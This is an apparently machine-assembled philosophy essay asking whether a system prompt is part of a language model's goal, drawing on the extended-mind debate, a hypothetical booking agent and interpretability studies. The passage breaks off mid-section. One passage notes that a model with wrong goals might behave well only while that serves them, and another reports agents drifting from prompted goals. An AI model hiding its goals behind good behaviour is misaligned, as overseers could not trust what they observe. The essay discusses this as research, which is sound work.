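# The coupling-constitution fallacy and the goals that prompts give to language models

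## Extended minds, prompts and goals

The extended mind thesis, in the philosophy of mind, is the claim that things outside a person's head, such as a notebook, can be parts of that person's mental states or processes. Its best-known critics, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that its defenders mistake what affects a mind for what is part of it, an error they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The two sides argued mostly about people, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar question, because a few sentences of input text, the prompt, can change such a program's goal. The prompt may only cause the goal, or it may be part of the goal, as a notebook might be part of someone's memory.

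### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave the thesis its name and its standard example in *The extended mind*. They begin with problem-solving in Tetris, where a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. They cite experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who estimate that rotating the shape mentally takes about a second. Pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to them as much a case of thinking as unaided mental rotation is. The button has the same computational structure as the implant, with some of the work moved outside the skull, so excluding it only because it is outside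 would assume the point in dispute.

From such cases they draw what philosophers now call the parity principle: if a part of the world functions as a process that we would readily count as cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

A critic could accept all this about processes and still hold that beliefs and desires are inside the head. Clark and Chalmers respond with the example of Inga and Otto. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears of the exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and walks there.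 Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what stored memory does for Inga. On their view, his belief consists partly of that entry.

Clark and Chalmers think it adds a needless step to say that Otto believes only that the museum is at whatever address his notebook gives, and then reads the address. The notebook would have to appear in the explanation of almost everything Otto does, much as if every explanation of Inga's actions had to mention her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, a duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook says 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, their difference in belief lies in the notebooks, on Clark and Chalmers's view.

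Whether the notebook's contents count as Otto's beliefs depends on how he uses it. He consults it constantly and trusts it; a guidebook opened once would be a much weaker case. Clark and Chalmers argue that people should use the word "belief" this way because the wider notion explains more, though they don't claim that everybody already does.

Clark and Chalmers say much less about goals than about beliefs. Otto's notebook holds the address, but his wish to see the exhibition is, as far as the story goes, in his head like anyone else's. They mention desires alongside beliefs when they argue that explanatory role is what matters, but they give only a passing example of a desire held outside the head, the waiter at a favorite restaurant who stores a regular's beliefs about his favorite meals. A prompt that sets a goal is more like a notebook with an entry such as "see the exhibition before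 it closes". Their argument about the address may or may not apply to that kind of entry.

### Causes and parts

Flour is part of a loaf of bread. The oven's heat and the recipe are not, though there would be no loaf without the heat, and a different recipe would have produced a different loaf. So showing that the loaf would be missing or different without something doesn't prove that it is part of the loaf, because the same is true of causes. Continuous influence doesn't prove it either. A loaf on a warming tray needs the tray for as long as it stays warm, but the tray is not part of the loaf.

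Flour partly constitutes a loaf of bread, while the oven only helps cause it. Philosophers call a causal link between a thing and a cognitive process, in one or both directions, "coupling". Nobody denies that Otto's brain and his notebook are coupled, but Clark and Chalmers also hold that the notebook entry partly constitutes his belief. Some of their evidence, such as the drop in competence when the outside component is removed, doesn't distinguish constitution from causation, since removing the oven also stops the baker from making a loaf. Adams and Aizawa therefore object that coupling isn't enough to show constitution.

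### What a prompt does to a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, put the average token at about three-quarters of a word. (Clark is the Andy Clark who helped devise the notebook example.) The model computes a probability for each token that might come next in a text. The software around it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and feeds the result back to the model, repeating the cycle until the answer is complete.

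*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes how a language model predicts the next token. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers, and at each layer a mechanism called self-attention updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the list for the final token reflects its whole context, and the model computes its prediction from that list.

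The argument about prompts depends on two sets of numbers, the model's weights and its activations. The weights determine how the model transforms any text. Training sets them, first by adjusting them until the model predicts huge amounts of existing text well, then usually by adjusting them further towards answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. They don't change when somebody uses the finished model. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its weights and the current text, so they change with the text and last only as long as the computation needs them.

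The context window is all the text that a model can take into account when it produces its next token. Its size varies widely. Smart and colleagues had to allow for an older OpenAI model's limit of 4,096 tokens for question and answer combined, while some tests of language models in 2025 used more than 140,000. The system prompt, which the operator (the company or person who deploys the model) sets in advance, usually comes at the start of the window, before the user's messages.

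An experiment by Smart and colleagues illustrates how much a system prompt can change a language model's answers. While building a chatbot to answer questions about Clark's philosophy, they put the same questions, for comparison, to the underlying model without the chatbot's library of Clark's writings. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model said it did not know the word "wideware", a term of Clark's, and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origin of the name. With a system prompt that asked it to impersonate Clark, it got both questions right. The comparison is small, because Smart and colleagues recorded one answer per question. But the weights were the same both times, so the information about Otto must already have been in them, most likely from training, and the system prompt determined whether the model used it.

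### What counts as a goal

Here, "goal" means a state that explains and predicts what a system pursues across varied circumstances. This is close to an old account of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires whenever these best explain sufficiently complex behavior, whatever happens inside the system.

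The clause about varied circumstances is there because a single action is weak evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well as long as doing so served them. It addresses this by testing behavior and also using probes, small programs trained to read information out of a model's activations.

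The definition leaves open where the state is. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, have required that a goal have an internal representation. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) starts from that requirement and examines models working on multi-step programming tasks. It finds that certain components of the network encode the next sub-goal, and that the same encoding can trigger that sub-goal in a different programming language, where the tokens are different. This is good evidence that at least some sub-goals have a counterpart in the activations. The prompt could still be part of the goal, though, since a goal could require an internal representation and also include something more.

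Some philosophers already treat written text as part of an artificial agent's psychology. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations and plans. It argues that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence written in that record, which makes the agent rather like Otto. It also describes agents whose behavior would be very hard to explain without referring to the goal of a Valentine's Day party.

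Whether language models have beliefs or goals is in dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that, if we understand beliefs and desires in undemanding terms, our habit of attributing them to models gives some reason to think models have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but they think it is still unsettled whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals. Smart and colleagues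 doubt that the term "belief" clearly applies to their chatbot, and they suggest that readers uneasy with talk of cognition speak of computation instead. Chalmers, in the abstract of a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits the systems we talk to with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

The question about prompts does not require settling that debate, because it is conditional. If a language model has goals in the sense defined above, is the prompt that gives it a goal part of that goal? Anyone who finds "goal" too strong can substitute "quasi-goal" without changing the question much. For someone who rejects quasi-goals as well, the question does not arise, because there is nothing for the prompt to be part of.

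### The booking agent

Suppose a travel company runs a language model as a booking agent with the system prompt "Book the cheapest fare that arrives before noon." A customer wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday. One flight costs €60 and lands at 14:30, another costs €95 and lands at 11:15, and a third costs €240, has wide seats and lands at 10:50. The agent books the €95 flight. If an €80 flight landing at 11:40 had been on sale, the agent would have booked that instead.

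Now the company replaces the system prompt with "Book the most comfortable fare." The model's weights, the customer and the flights are the same, but the model books the €240 seat.

If the €95 flight sells out, both prompts lead to the same booking, because the €240 flight is then the cheapest that lands before noon. An observer who saw only that purchase could not tell which goal the agent had. Over a range of Fridays and price lists, the two patterns of bookings differ, and "it is after the cheapest fare before noon" predicts only one of them. So the agent has a different goal under each prompt, in the sense defined above.

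The agent is invented, but researchers study similar systems. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports tests of agents that received a goal in their system prompt and then worked through long interactions, some under pressure to take up a competing goal. Some models later stated a goal that had drifted from the original, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in 240 runs. A goal given by a prompt can therefore last through a long run of work, at least in some models, so it is reasonable to treat it as a state of the agent instead of a passing reaction to the latest message.

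Clark and Chalmers's reasoning seems to apply almost directly to the two booking agents, which have the same weights but different prompts, just as Otto and Twin Otto are alike from the skin inwards but have different notebooks. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a model's activations are inside it too. These differ once the agents process their prompts, and those differences might be the whole of the goal.

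In that case the sentence about cheap fares could be a cause of the agent's goal without being part of it, as a recipe is a cause of a loaf. The model processes the sentence, and the resulting activations carry the goal. Or the sentence could be part of the goal, as the notebook entry is part of Otto's belief on Clark and Chalmers's view. On this second reading, the sentence remains in the context window while the agent works, the model can use it in computing every new token, and an account of the agent's goal would be incomplete without it.

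## Adams and Aizawa's objection, stated for prompts

The most natural argument for counting the booking agent's prompt as part of its goal is that a new prompt gives the agent a new goal. Adams and Aizawa hold that arguments of this kind don't work. In the simple version of their objection, they reject the step from being coupled to a cognitive process to being part of it. In the system version, they reject arguments that first combine a person and a tool into one cognitive system. Both versions are about people who use things like pencils and notebooks, so they need some adapting to apply to prompts.

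### Coupled, therefore part

Adams and Aizawa made the simple version of the objection in *The bounds of cognition* (2001), before they had named it. They were answering a passage in which Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a tool as a coupled system, where each acts on the other and both help govern what the person does. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the coupled process is as much a cognitive process as one wholly in the head.

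Adams and Aizawa reply with the example of a thermostat. Inside it, a strip of two metals expands and contracts with the temperature of the room. This switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature again. The strip and the heater affect each other, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Their other example is the kidney. The heart's pumping and the width of the blood vessels both influence how it filters blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidney.

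In 2001, the distinction between coupling and constitution was a side point for Adams and Aizawa. They thought that Clark and Chalmers understood it perfectly well, and that their real mistake was to claim that processes outside the head are just like those inside it. They came to think it mattered more as they found other writers confusing coupling with constitution. Adams and Aizawa (2008) gave the coupling-constitution fallacy its own chapter in *The bounds of cognition*, a book with the same title as their 2001 article.

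Adams and Aizawa state the objection in general form in their 2009 chapter, *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*. They object to inferring that X is part of a cognitive process from the fact that X is causally connected to one. They admit that hardly anyone states the inference this way, and that the people they accuse usually deny making it. They call their version a reconstruction and quote their opponents at length to support it.

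One of those opponents is the philosopher Robert Wilson, who describes a person solving Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides wooden rectangles around a frame. The player repeatedly looks, thinks and moves, and Wilson says this interaction with the board develops the thinking and makes it possible. Adams and Aizawa point out that this could mean two things. If Wilson means that the board helps the player think, he is right, but he hasn't shown that the player's mind extends into the board. If he means that the board is part of the thinking, his only reason for it is the interaction. The sentence "the prompt makes the agent's goal what it is" has the same two readings.

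The chapter also discusses intentions, which are closer to goals than puzzle-solving is. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs holds that intentions are often spread across several people and their surroundings. In his example, John spills a beer and says he wonders if there is a towel behind the bar. Nicole fetches one, and John thanks her and adds that he was only thinking aloud. Gibbs thinks Nicole's response changed what John originally intended. Adams and Aizawa think John's intention stayed the same throughout. Even if Nicole did change it, they say, she would have influenced his intention without being part of it.

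Adams and Aizawa add an example of their own, in which I ask you to pass the salt and my request helps cause your intention to pass it. Your intention is therefore not the product of your mind alone, but it may still consist entirely of events inside your head. Of all their examples, this one is the most like a prompt, because one party's words give another party something to pursue. They claim only that someone who locates the intention in the head can accept everything in the example, not that the example proves the intention is there.

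Adams and Aizawa's best-known examples come from their 2010 chapter *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, which opens with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because, they imagine Clark answering, it was coupled to the mathematician. They then say that the reasoning that makes Otto's notebook part of his memory would also make a rock part of someone's memory, if that person always carried, used and trusted it. Finally, they describe how a nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical where the two meet. The release is coupled to the contraction but is not part of it, and the nerve is not part of the muscle.

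The nerve is the best of these examples. The pencil joke depends on the idea that a pencil might think by itself, which no defender of the extended mind needs to hold. Adams and Aizawa also concede that the pencil doesn't fit one of Clark's conditions very well, that the person can easily get information out of the object. The rock fits it no better. Otto trusts his notebook in the sense that he believes what is written in it, and a rock has nothing written on it to believe. So a defender can reject both examples without giving up much. The nerve's connection to the muscle is as close and dependable as anyone could ask for, yet the nerve isn't part of the muscle. One such case refutes the rule that whatever is coupled to a process is part of that process.

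Few philosophers would now explicitly defend that rule. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2010) accepts that people widely recognize the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but complains that defenders of extended cognition underestimate how often they still use such arguments.

### Part of a system, therefore a place where thinking happens

Some arguments for the extended mind have two steps. They infer from the causal connections between a person and a tool that the two make up a cognitive system, and then conclude that cognition takes place throughout the system. The 2008 book discusses the difference between extended systems and extended processes in a separate chapter. Adams and Aizawa had already drawn this distinction in 2001, when they allowed that a gardener and her lopping shears might count as one system but denied that the processes in her muscles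 therefore continue into the shears.

In their 2009 chapter, Adams and Aizawa grant, for the sake of argument, that a person with a notebook or a laptop is a cognitive system. They reject the further step of concluding that cognition takes place in the notebook or laptop, because a system that does something can have components that don't do it. An air-conditioning system includes a thermostat and an evaporation coil. The air cools as it passes over the coil, and perhaps that process is air-conditioning, but the opening and closing of a circuit in the thermostat is not. In a sound system, the speakers produce sound and the volume control doesn't. In a computer, the fan moves air and the processor gives off heat, and neither of these processes is computing, even in a generous sense of the word.

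Aizawa's blog post *K&F on the A&A AC System* (2011) quotes Julian Kiverstein and Mirko Farina's objection to the air-conditioning example. They find it odd to say that the coil cools the air on its own. If the coil is taken out of the system, the house won't get any cooler, so the cooling depends on all the components working together. Aizawa replies that the coil is where things are cold, as anyone can tell by touching it. He adds that even if the cooling extends into the compressor and whatever else is necessary for it, no cooling happens in the ducts and the blower, which only distribute the air.

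That reply is enough to protect the general point, but the concession is not a good test of what belongs to a process. It counts a component as part of the cooling because the cooling can't happen without it, but an oven is necessary for baking a loaf without being part of the loaf. If necessity were the test, the booking agent's prompt would pass, since without it the agent would have no particular kind of fare to look for, but the electricity supply would pass too.

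Kiverstein and Farina also argue that cognitive systems differ from air conditioners in how they come about. As Aizawa quotes them in *K&F on the Differences between AC systems and Cognitive Systems* (2011), the components of an air conditioner get their functions by design, whereas a brain learns to work with the external objects that its culture provides. They think this difference may settle the question in favor of extended cognition. A language model fits their description fairly well, since in a sense it has learned to work with whatever text is in its context window. But nerves and muscles also develop together and come to depend on each other, yet the nerve does not become part of the muscle. A shared history explains why two things work well together, but it doesn't settle whether one is part of the other.

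A better complaint about the system version is that it attacks a claim that defenders of the extended mind may not need. Lawrence Shapiro raises it in *A review of Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, The Bounds of Cognition* (2009). He points out that circulation spans the heart, the arteries and the veins. If someone asks whether circulation takes place in one particular vein, he thinks the best answer is that events in the vein are part of the overall process of circulation. Similarly, someone could say that a notebook is part of a process of remembering without saying that any remembering goes on inside the notebook.

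The claim about prompts is that a sentence about cheap fares is one of the things that the agent's goal consists of. It doesn't require that the sentence wants anything, or that any pursuit of fares happens in it. The volume control and the thermostat don't refute this claim, because they are examples of components in which the system's characteristic activity doesn't happen. But they do show that belonging to the system isn't enough reason to accept the claim. Shapiro raises the same difficulty about notebooks. He says that even if defenders deny that thinking happens in a notebook, they still have to explain why the notebook is a constituent of the process and not one of its causes.

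### The booking agent's prompt

No published work appears to state Adams and Aizawa's objection for prompts, so the argument below is a reconstruction. The closest work is by Smart and colleagues, whose chatbot adds passages from Clark's writings to its prompt. They conclude that the resulting system is not an extended one, but they are asking where the chatbot's knowledge is rather than about its goals.

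Applied to the booking agent, the simple argument goes like this:

1. The agent's system prompt reliably steers which flights it books.
2. If the company replaces the prompt about cheap fares with the one about comfort, the agent pursues something different.
3. So the prompt is coupled to the process by which the agent chooses flights.
4. So the prompt is part of the agent's goal.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of the agent as described, and statement 3 follows from them, given that coupling is just a causal link. But the step from 3 to 4 fails. The agent would behave the same way if the prompt only caused its goal, so we can't tell from its behavior whether the prompt constitutes the goal or only causes it.

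Suppose that nobody at the travel company types prompts. An employee picks "cheapest before noon" or "most comfortable" from a menu on a settings page, and the software writes the matching sentence into the system prompt. The menu setting reliably steers which flights the agent books, and changing it changes what the agent pursues. If the step from 3 to 4 were valid, the agent's goal would include the menu setting, the employee's choice, and the email in which a manager asked her to make it. In 2001 Adams and Aizawa warned about this consequence in the case of people. If being causally connected to a cognitive process were enough for being part of it, cognition would spread into everything, a problem known as cognitive bloat.

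A defender of the prompt would probably reply that the prompt differs from the menu because the menu affects the agent only through the prompt, while the model can keep using the prompt itself as it works. That may be a good answer, but it adds a premise about one special kind of coupling to the argument above.

The system version of the argument also fails. The company's booking system consists of a model, a prompt, software that picks each token, a connection to the airlines' price lists and a service that takes payments. Even if this system pursues the cheapest fare before noon, the payment service is not part of that goal, since the agent would pursue the same fare if the company changed its bank. So being a component of the system doesn't make the prompt part of the goal.

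What would the missing premise have to say? It would have to do several things at once:

- It would have to pick out a relation narrower than coupling, and state that whatever stands in that relation to a goal is part of the goal.
- The relation would have to hold between the booking agent's prompt and its goal.
- It would have to exclude things that are clearly only causes, such as the menu setting, or the request in the salt example.
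- It would have to be about the goal. A premise that makes the prompt part of the booking system leads straight back to the system version.
- There would have to be some reason to believe it apart from the wish to count prompts as parts of goals.

Philosophers have proposed several premises of roughly this kind for people. Adams and Aizawa say that whether a thing is part of a cognitive process depends on its nature, so we need a mark of the cognitive. Clark relies on the conditions under which a person's cognitive system incorporates an object. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who helped to name the fallacy) and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think the accusation raises the good question of when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system has to deal in meanings in a distinctive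 way, for which the system as a whole takes responsibility. It is hard to say whether a model and its prompt could meet that condition. If a typing error in the prompt makes the agent book the wrong flights, customers will hold the travel company responsible, and the company can hardly blame the model and the prompt jointly.

### What the charge leaves open

An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. "Some flights to Lisbon arrive before noon, so the €95 flight arrives before noon" is invalid, even though the €95 flight lands at 11:15. Likewise, the failure of the step from 3 to 4 doesn't settle whether the prompt is part of the goal or merely a cause of it.

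Adams and Aizawa hold that human cognition happens inside the skull as a matter of fact, not of necessity, a position they call contingent intracranialism. In 2001 they compared cognition with digestion. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested contents, so part of their digestion happens outside the body. Adams and Aizawa say cognition could have turned out like that but didn't. In the 2009 chapter they imagine synthetic cells that replace the light-sensitive cells of the retina and behave just as the natural ones do. If perception is cognitive and begins at the retina, a person with such cells would have cognitive processes that extend beyond the boundary of the organism.

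So Adams and Aizawa's case against actual extended minds also depends on evidence about brains and the tools that people use. They argue, for example, that human memory follows regularities that notebooks and address lists don't share, and that brains process information differently from DVD players. Whatever this evidence shows about Otto, it has no direct bearing on a language model, which has no skull and uses the same computations to turn its prompt and its own earlier output into activations. Their logical point, that coupling doesn't establish constitution, still applies to prompts, but anyone who says that a prompt is only a cause of a goal needs other evidence.

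In 2013, Kagan and Lassiter argued that it is itself a fallacy to use the coupling-constitution fallacy to rule out possible cases of extended cognition. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, quotes their central step, which is that two properties can be distinct even if having one guarantees having the other. For example, being an animal with kidneys is different from being a chordate (the group that includes vertebrates), but a law of nature could still make every animal with kidneys a chordate. Likewise, coupling and constitution could be different relations even if things that stand in the first always stood in the second.

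Kagan and Lassiter's logic is correct, but it doesn't refute Adams and Aizawa's main point. Adams and Aizawa's 2010 chapter does say in a single sentence that the two relations are distinct and that coupling doesn't entail parthood. The criticism would succeed if Adams and Aizawa had inferred the second claim from the first. But the nerve and the muscle support the second claim directly, because they are coupled and neither is part of the other.

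Kagan and Lassiter make a stronger point about how much the examples prove. The nerve example refutes the rule that every coupled thing is a part, but it doesn't refute a rule about some narrower kind of coupling, and the argument about prompts needs a rule of that kind as its missing premise. Kagan and Lassiter are also right that the charge of fallacy can't establish that a thing is not part of a mind. Someone who argued "the case for prompts commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, so prompts are only causes" would be making that mistake. Adams and Aizawa mostly avoid it, because they give separate reasons for thinking that cognition takes place in the head.

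Piredda goes further than Kagan and Lassiter. She thinks that defenders of the extended mind should accept the inference from coupling to constitution, because it is part of their theory. She thinks the charge of fallacy has force only if we assume that a cognitive system ends where the individual does. If we drop that assumption, we need some other way to find a system's boundaries, and she thinks the best one available is to observe what is coupled to what. She adds that the coupling must be, among other things, reliable and lasting. This gives her inference an extra premise, so it is no longer the one that Adams and Aizawa call a fallacy, though they could dispute the premise on its merits.

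A more modest reading of her proposal is that coupling is a clue to constitution but doesn't guarantee it. A clue can be useful even if it sometimes misleads, but it has to be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The prompt does influence the booking agent, and a prompt with no influence could hardly be part of the goal. But a prompt that merely caused the goal would have the same influence as one that was part of it, so the influence doesn't favor either view.

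## Which prompt, and part of which goal

In the claim that the prompt is part of the booking agent's goal, each main term has more than one meaning. "Prompt" can mean the sentence in the travel company's settings file, the tokens of that sentence in the context window of one conversation, or the activations that the model computes from those tokens. "Goal" can mean a lasting disposition, such as the agent's readiness to pick the cheapest morning arrival whatever the date and the prices, or the state that guides the choice it is making now. The goal also needs a host, the thing whose goal it is, which could be the bare model, whose weights serve many customers at once, or one running conversation, or the assistant character that the customer seems to be talking to.

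That makes eighteen combinations, and the objection is much stronger against some than against others. The settings file is an easy case. Suppose the company's software copies the sentence from the file at the start of each conversation. If someone deletes the file a minute later, the tokens are already in the window, and the agent keeps looking for cheap fares. The file only supplied the tokens, so it is a cause of the goal in the same way as the employee's choice from a menu. The tokens and the activations are harder cases because they stay in use while the agent works.

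### How a model uses its prompt

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes self-attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, as a kind of lookup. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key indicates what kind of information is available at that position, and the value contains the information. The software stores both in what engineers call the KV cache. When the model processes a later token, it computes another list, a query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well, and uses the total to update the new token's own list of numbers. Each layer runs several of these lookups, called attention heads, in parallel.

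To get the weights, the model scores how well each key matches the query, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the weights add up to one. For example, an attention head that is helping the agent choose a flight might score the three tokens of the prompt "Cheapest fare please" as 2, 0 and 0. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the sum is 9.39, and the weights are 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, for "cheapest" and 1/9.39, or 0.11, for each of the other two.

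To keep the example small, each value is a single number. A positive number pushes the choice towards low prices, a negative one pushes it towards comfort, and zero does neither. "Cheapest" has the value 1, "comfiest" has −1, and the other words have 0.

| Prompt | Scores | Weights | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fare please | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Comfiest fare please | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.79 |
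| Fare please | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

Swapping the word that carries the goal reverses the output. The head still works without that word, because the weights still add up to one, but the output no longer favors any kind of fare. The agent would then have to choose based on whatever preferences it got from training.

The example is simplified. The new token's own key and value also enter the calculation, and values in real models are long lists. "Fare" would also carry some information from "cheapest", because the model processed it afterwards, so information about the goal spreads to later positions. Real models also do many more lookups. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, when Meta's Llama 3 70B predicts the token after a text of 100 tokens, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). By the same count, a system prompt of nine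 tokens would have 5,760 links to each new token.

So a prompt has a lasting influence, unlike a match, which has no further effect on a fire once it is lit. Someone who argues that the prompt is part of the goal needs this difference to distinguish the prompt from the menu setting. But lasting influence is not enough to make something a part, as the warming tray keeps affecting the loaf without being part of it.

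The influence also runs in one direction. The keys and values at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the customer's later messages can't alter those of the system prompt. Those messages can only change the queries, and so how much weight the prompt gets. Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a tool as acting on each other, which doesn't fit a prompt, at least until we count the text the model adds to the window. An agent can also drift from its original goal while the stored keys and values of its prompt stay the same, so the prompt can't be the whole goal, though it could still be part of it.

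### Tokens or activations

After the model has processed the system prompt, it uses the keys and values stored in its cache rather than the text. If an engineer erased the sentence about cheap fares from the record of the conversation but left the cache alone, the next token would be the same.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment in which they changed a model's cache but not the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model, a conversation that had gradually led it to talk as if it were conscious. Then they edited the stored keys and values for the model's own past replies, shifting them by about 15% towards its usual assistant character. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The model's behavior followed the activations when they conflicted with the text.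 Beckmann and Butlin describe their results as preliminary, and they tested only one model and edited the cache for its replies instead of for a system prompt.

This makes the activations look like the better candidate for part of the goal, but the tokens last longer. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually doesn't move the cache, because that would take a lot of storage and bandwidth. The new server processes the whole text again and, if it runs the same model, restores almost exactly the same keys and values.

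The claim that a prompt is part of a goal means different things depending on whether "prompt" refers to the tokens or the activations. If it refers to the activations, Adams and Aizawa could accept the claim without giving up anything they believe about people, because activations are inside a model just as thoughts are inside a brain. The claim resembles the one about Otto's notebook only if "prompt" refers to the tokens.

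### The internalist's account

Someone who thinks that a model's goals are entirely inside it can accept all of this. On the best version of this view, the sentence about cheap fares puts the model into an inner state that makes it compare prices, discard the flight that lands at 14:30 and book the one for €95. That state is the goal, and the sentence only causes it, as my request for the salt causes your intention to pass it.

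The philosopher Robert Rupert holds a view of this kind about people. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he prefers the embedded view to the extended mind thesis. On the embedded view, thinking depends heavily on outside things, but cognition itself takes place within the head (Wilson 2013). Rupert treats the two views as competing interpretations of the same evidence about how people use their surroundings, and he thinks the embedded view is the more conservative.

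The embedded view fits what happens when the travel company changes the booking agent's prompt, and it also explains how different prompts can give an agent the same goal. The company could write its instruction in Portuguese, or train the preference into the weights without using a prompt. If the same inner state results each time, it is natural to identify the goal with that state. *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, the programming study described earlier, gives this some support because it found that one encoding can trigger the same sub-goal in two programming languages.

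A defender of the extended mind can answer the argument from a shared state. On Clark and Chalmers's view, Otto and Inga share a belief, although only Otto's is partly in a notebook. So two agents could share an inner state that is the whole goal in one of them and only part of the goal in the other.

The internalist also has to decide where the inside of a language model ends. Rupert could use the boundary of the organism. For a model, the obvious choice is to count all activations as inside and the tokens as outside, but the activations include the stored keys and values of the prompt, while the state that determines the choice of flight is at the position of the token being produced. If the stored keys and values belong to the goal, then in one sense the prompt is part of the goal after all. If they only cause the state that determines the choice, the internalist is applying the distinction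 between coupling and constitution inside the model, and the goal is only a state that the model has to recompute for every token.

### Looking for the inner state

Whether a model has an inner state of this kind is partly an empirical question, and the grid-world experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* are directly relevant to it. The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained an instruction to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible and a map that used symbols for walls, open squares, the agent's position and the goal. The model reasoned in words and then gave one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

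The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a map made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular maps looked.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the contents of every square from the model's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It recovered the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, though it often marked neighboring squares as the goal too. A linear probe did much worse (39.1% on the 11-by-11 maps, against 75.7% for the network).

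Another probe predicted the model's next move from its activations with 41.5% accuracy before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover. At best, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the first probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the layout of the map towards encoding the next action.

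The result most favorable to the internalist is that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map that the probe decoded from the activations. The agent may have been heading for the goal location encoded in its activations rather than the one given in the prompt. With only four possible moves, though, some of these matches must be coincidences.

The researchers also ran the model on a second map, with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, either at the tokens of the map or at the token just before the answer. So a probe can read information from a layer that doesn't by itself control what the model does. An internalist would need to look for the goal across many layers, and apparently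 at earlier tokens in the prompt as well as at the end.

The study is limited to one small model and a simple task. A more serious limit for the question about prompts is that the layout varied but the objective didn't. A probe that finds the goal square shows that the model represents where the goal is, but it doesn't show that any activation represents that square as the thing to reach, which is the state the internalist identifies with the goal.

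### Prompts that select and prompts that supply

Some prompts mainly bring out a disposition that the model already has. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work. A model learns to predict text by and about many people, real and fictional, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

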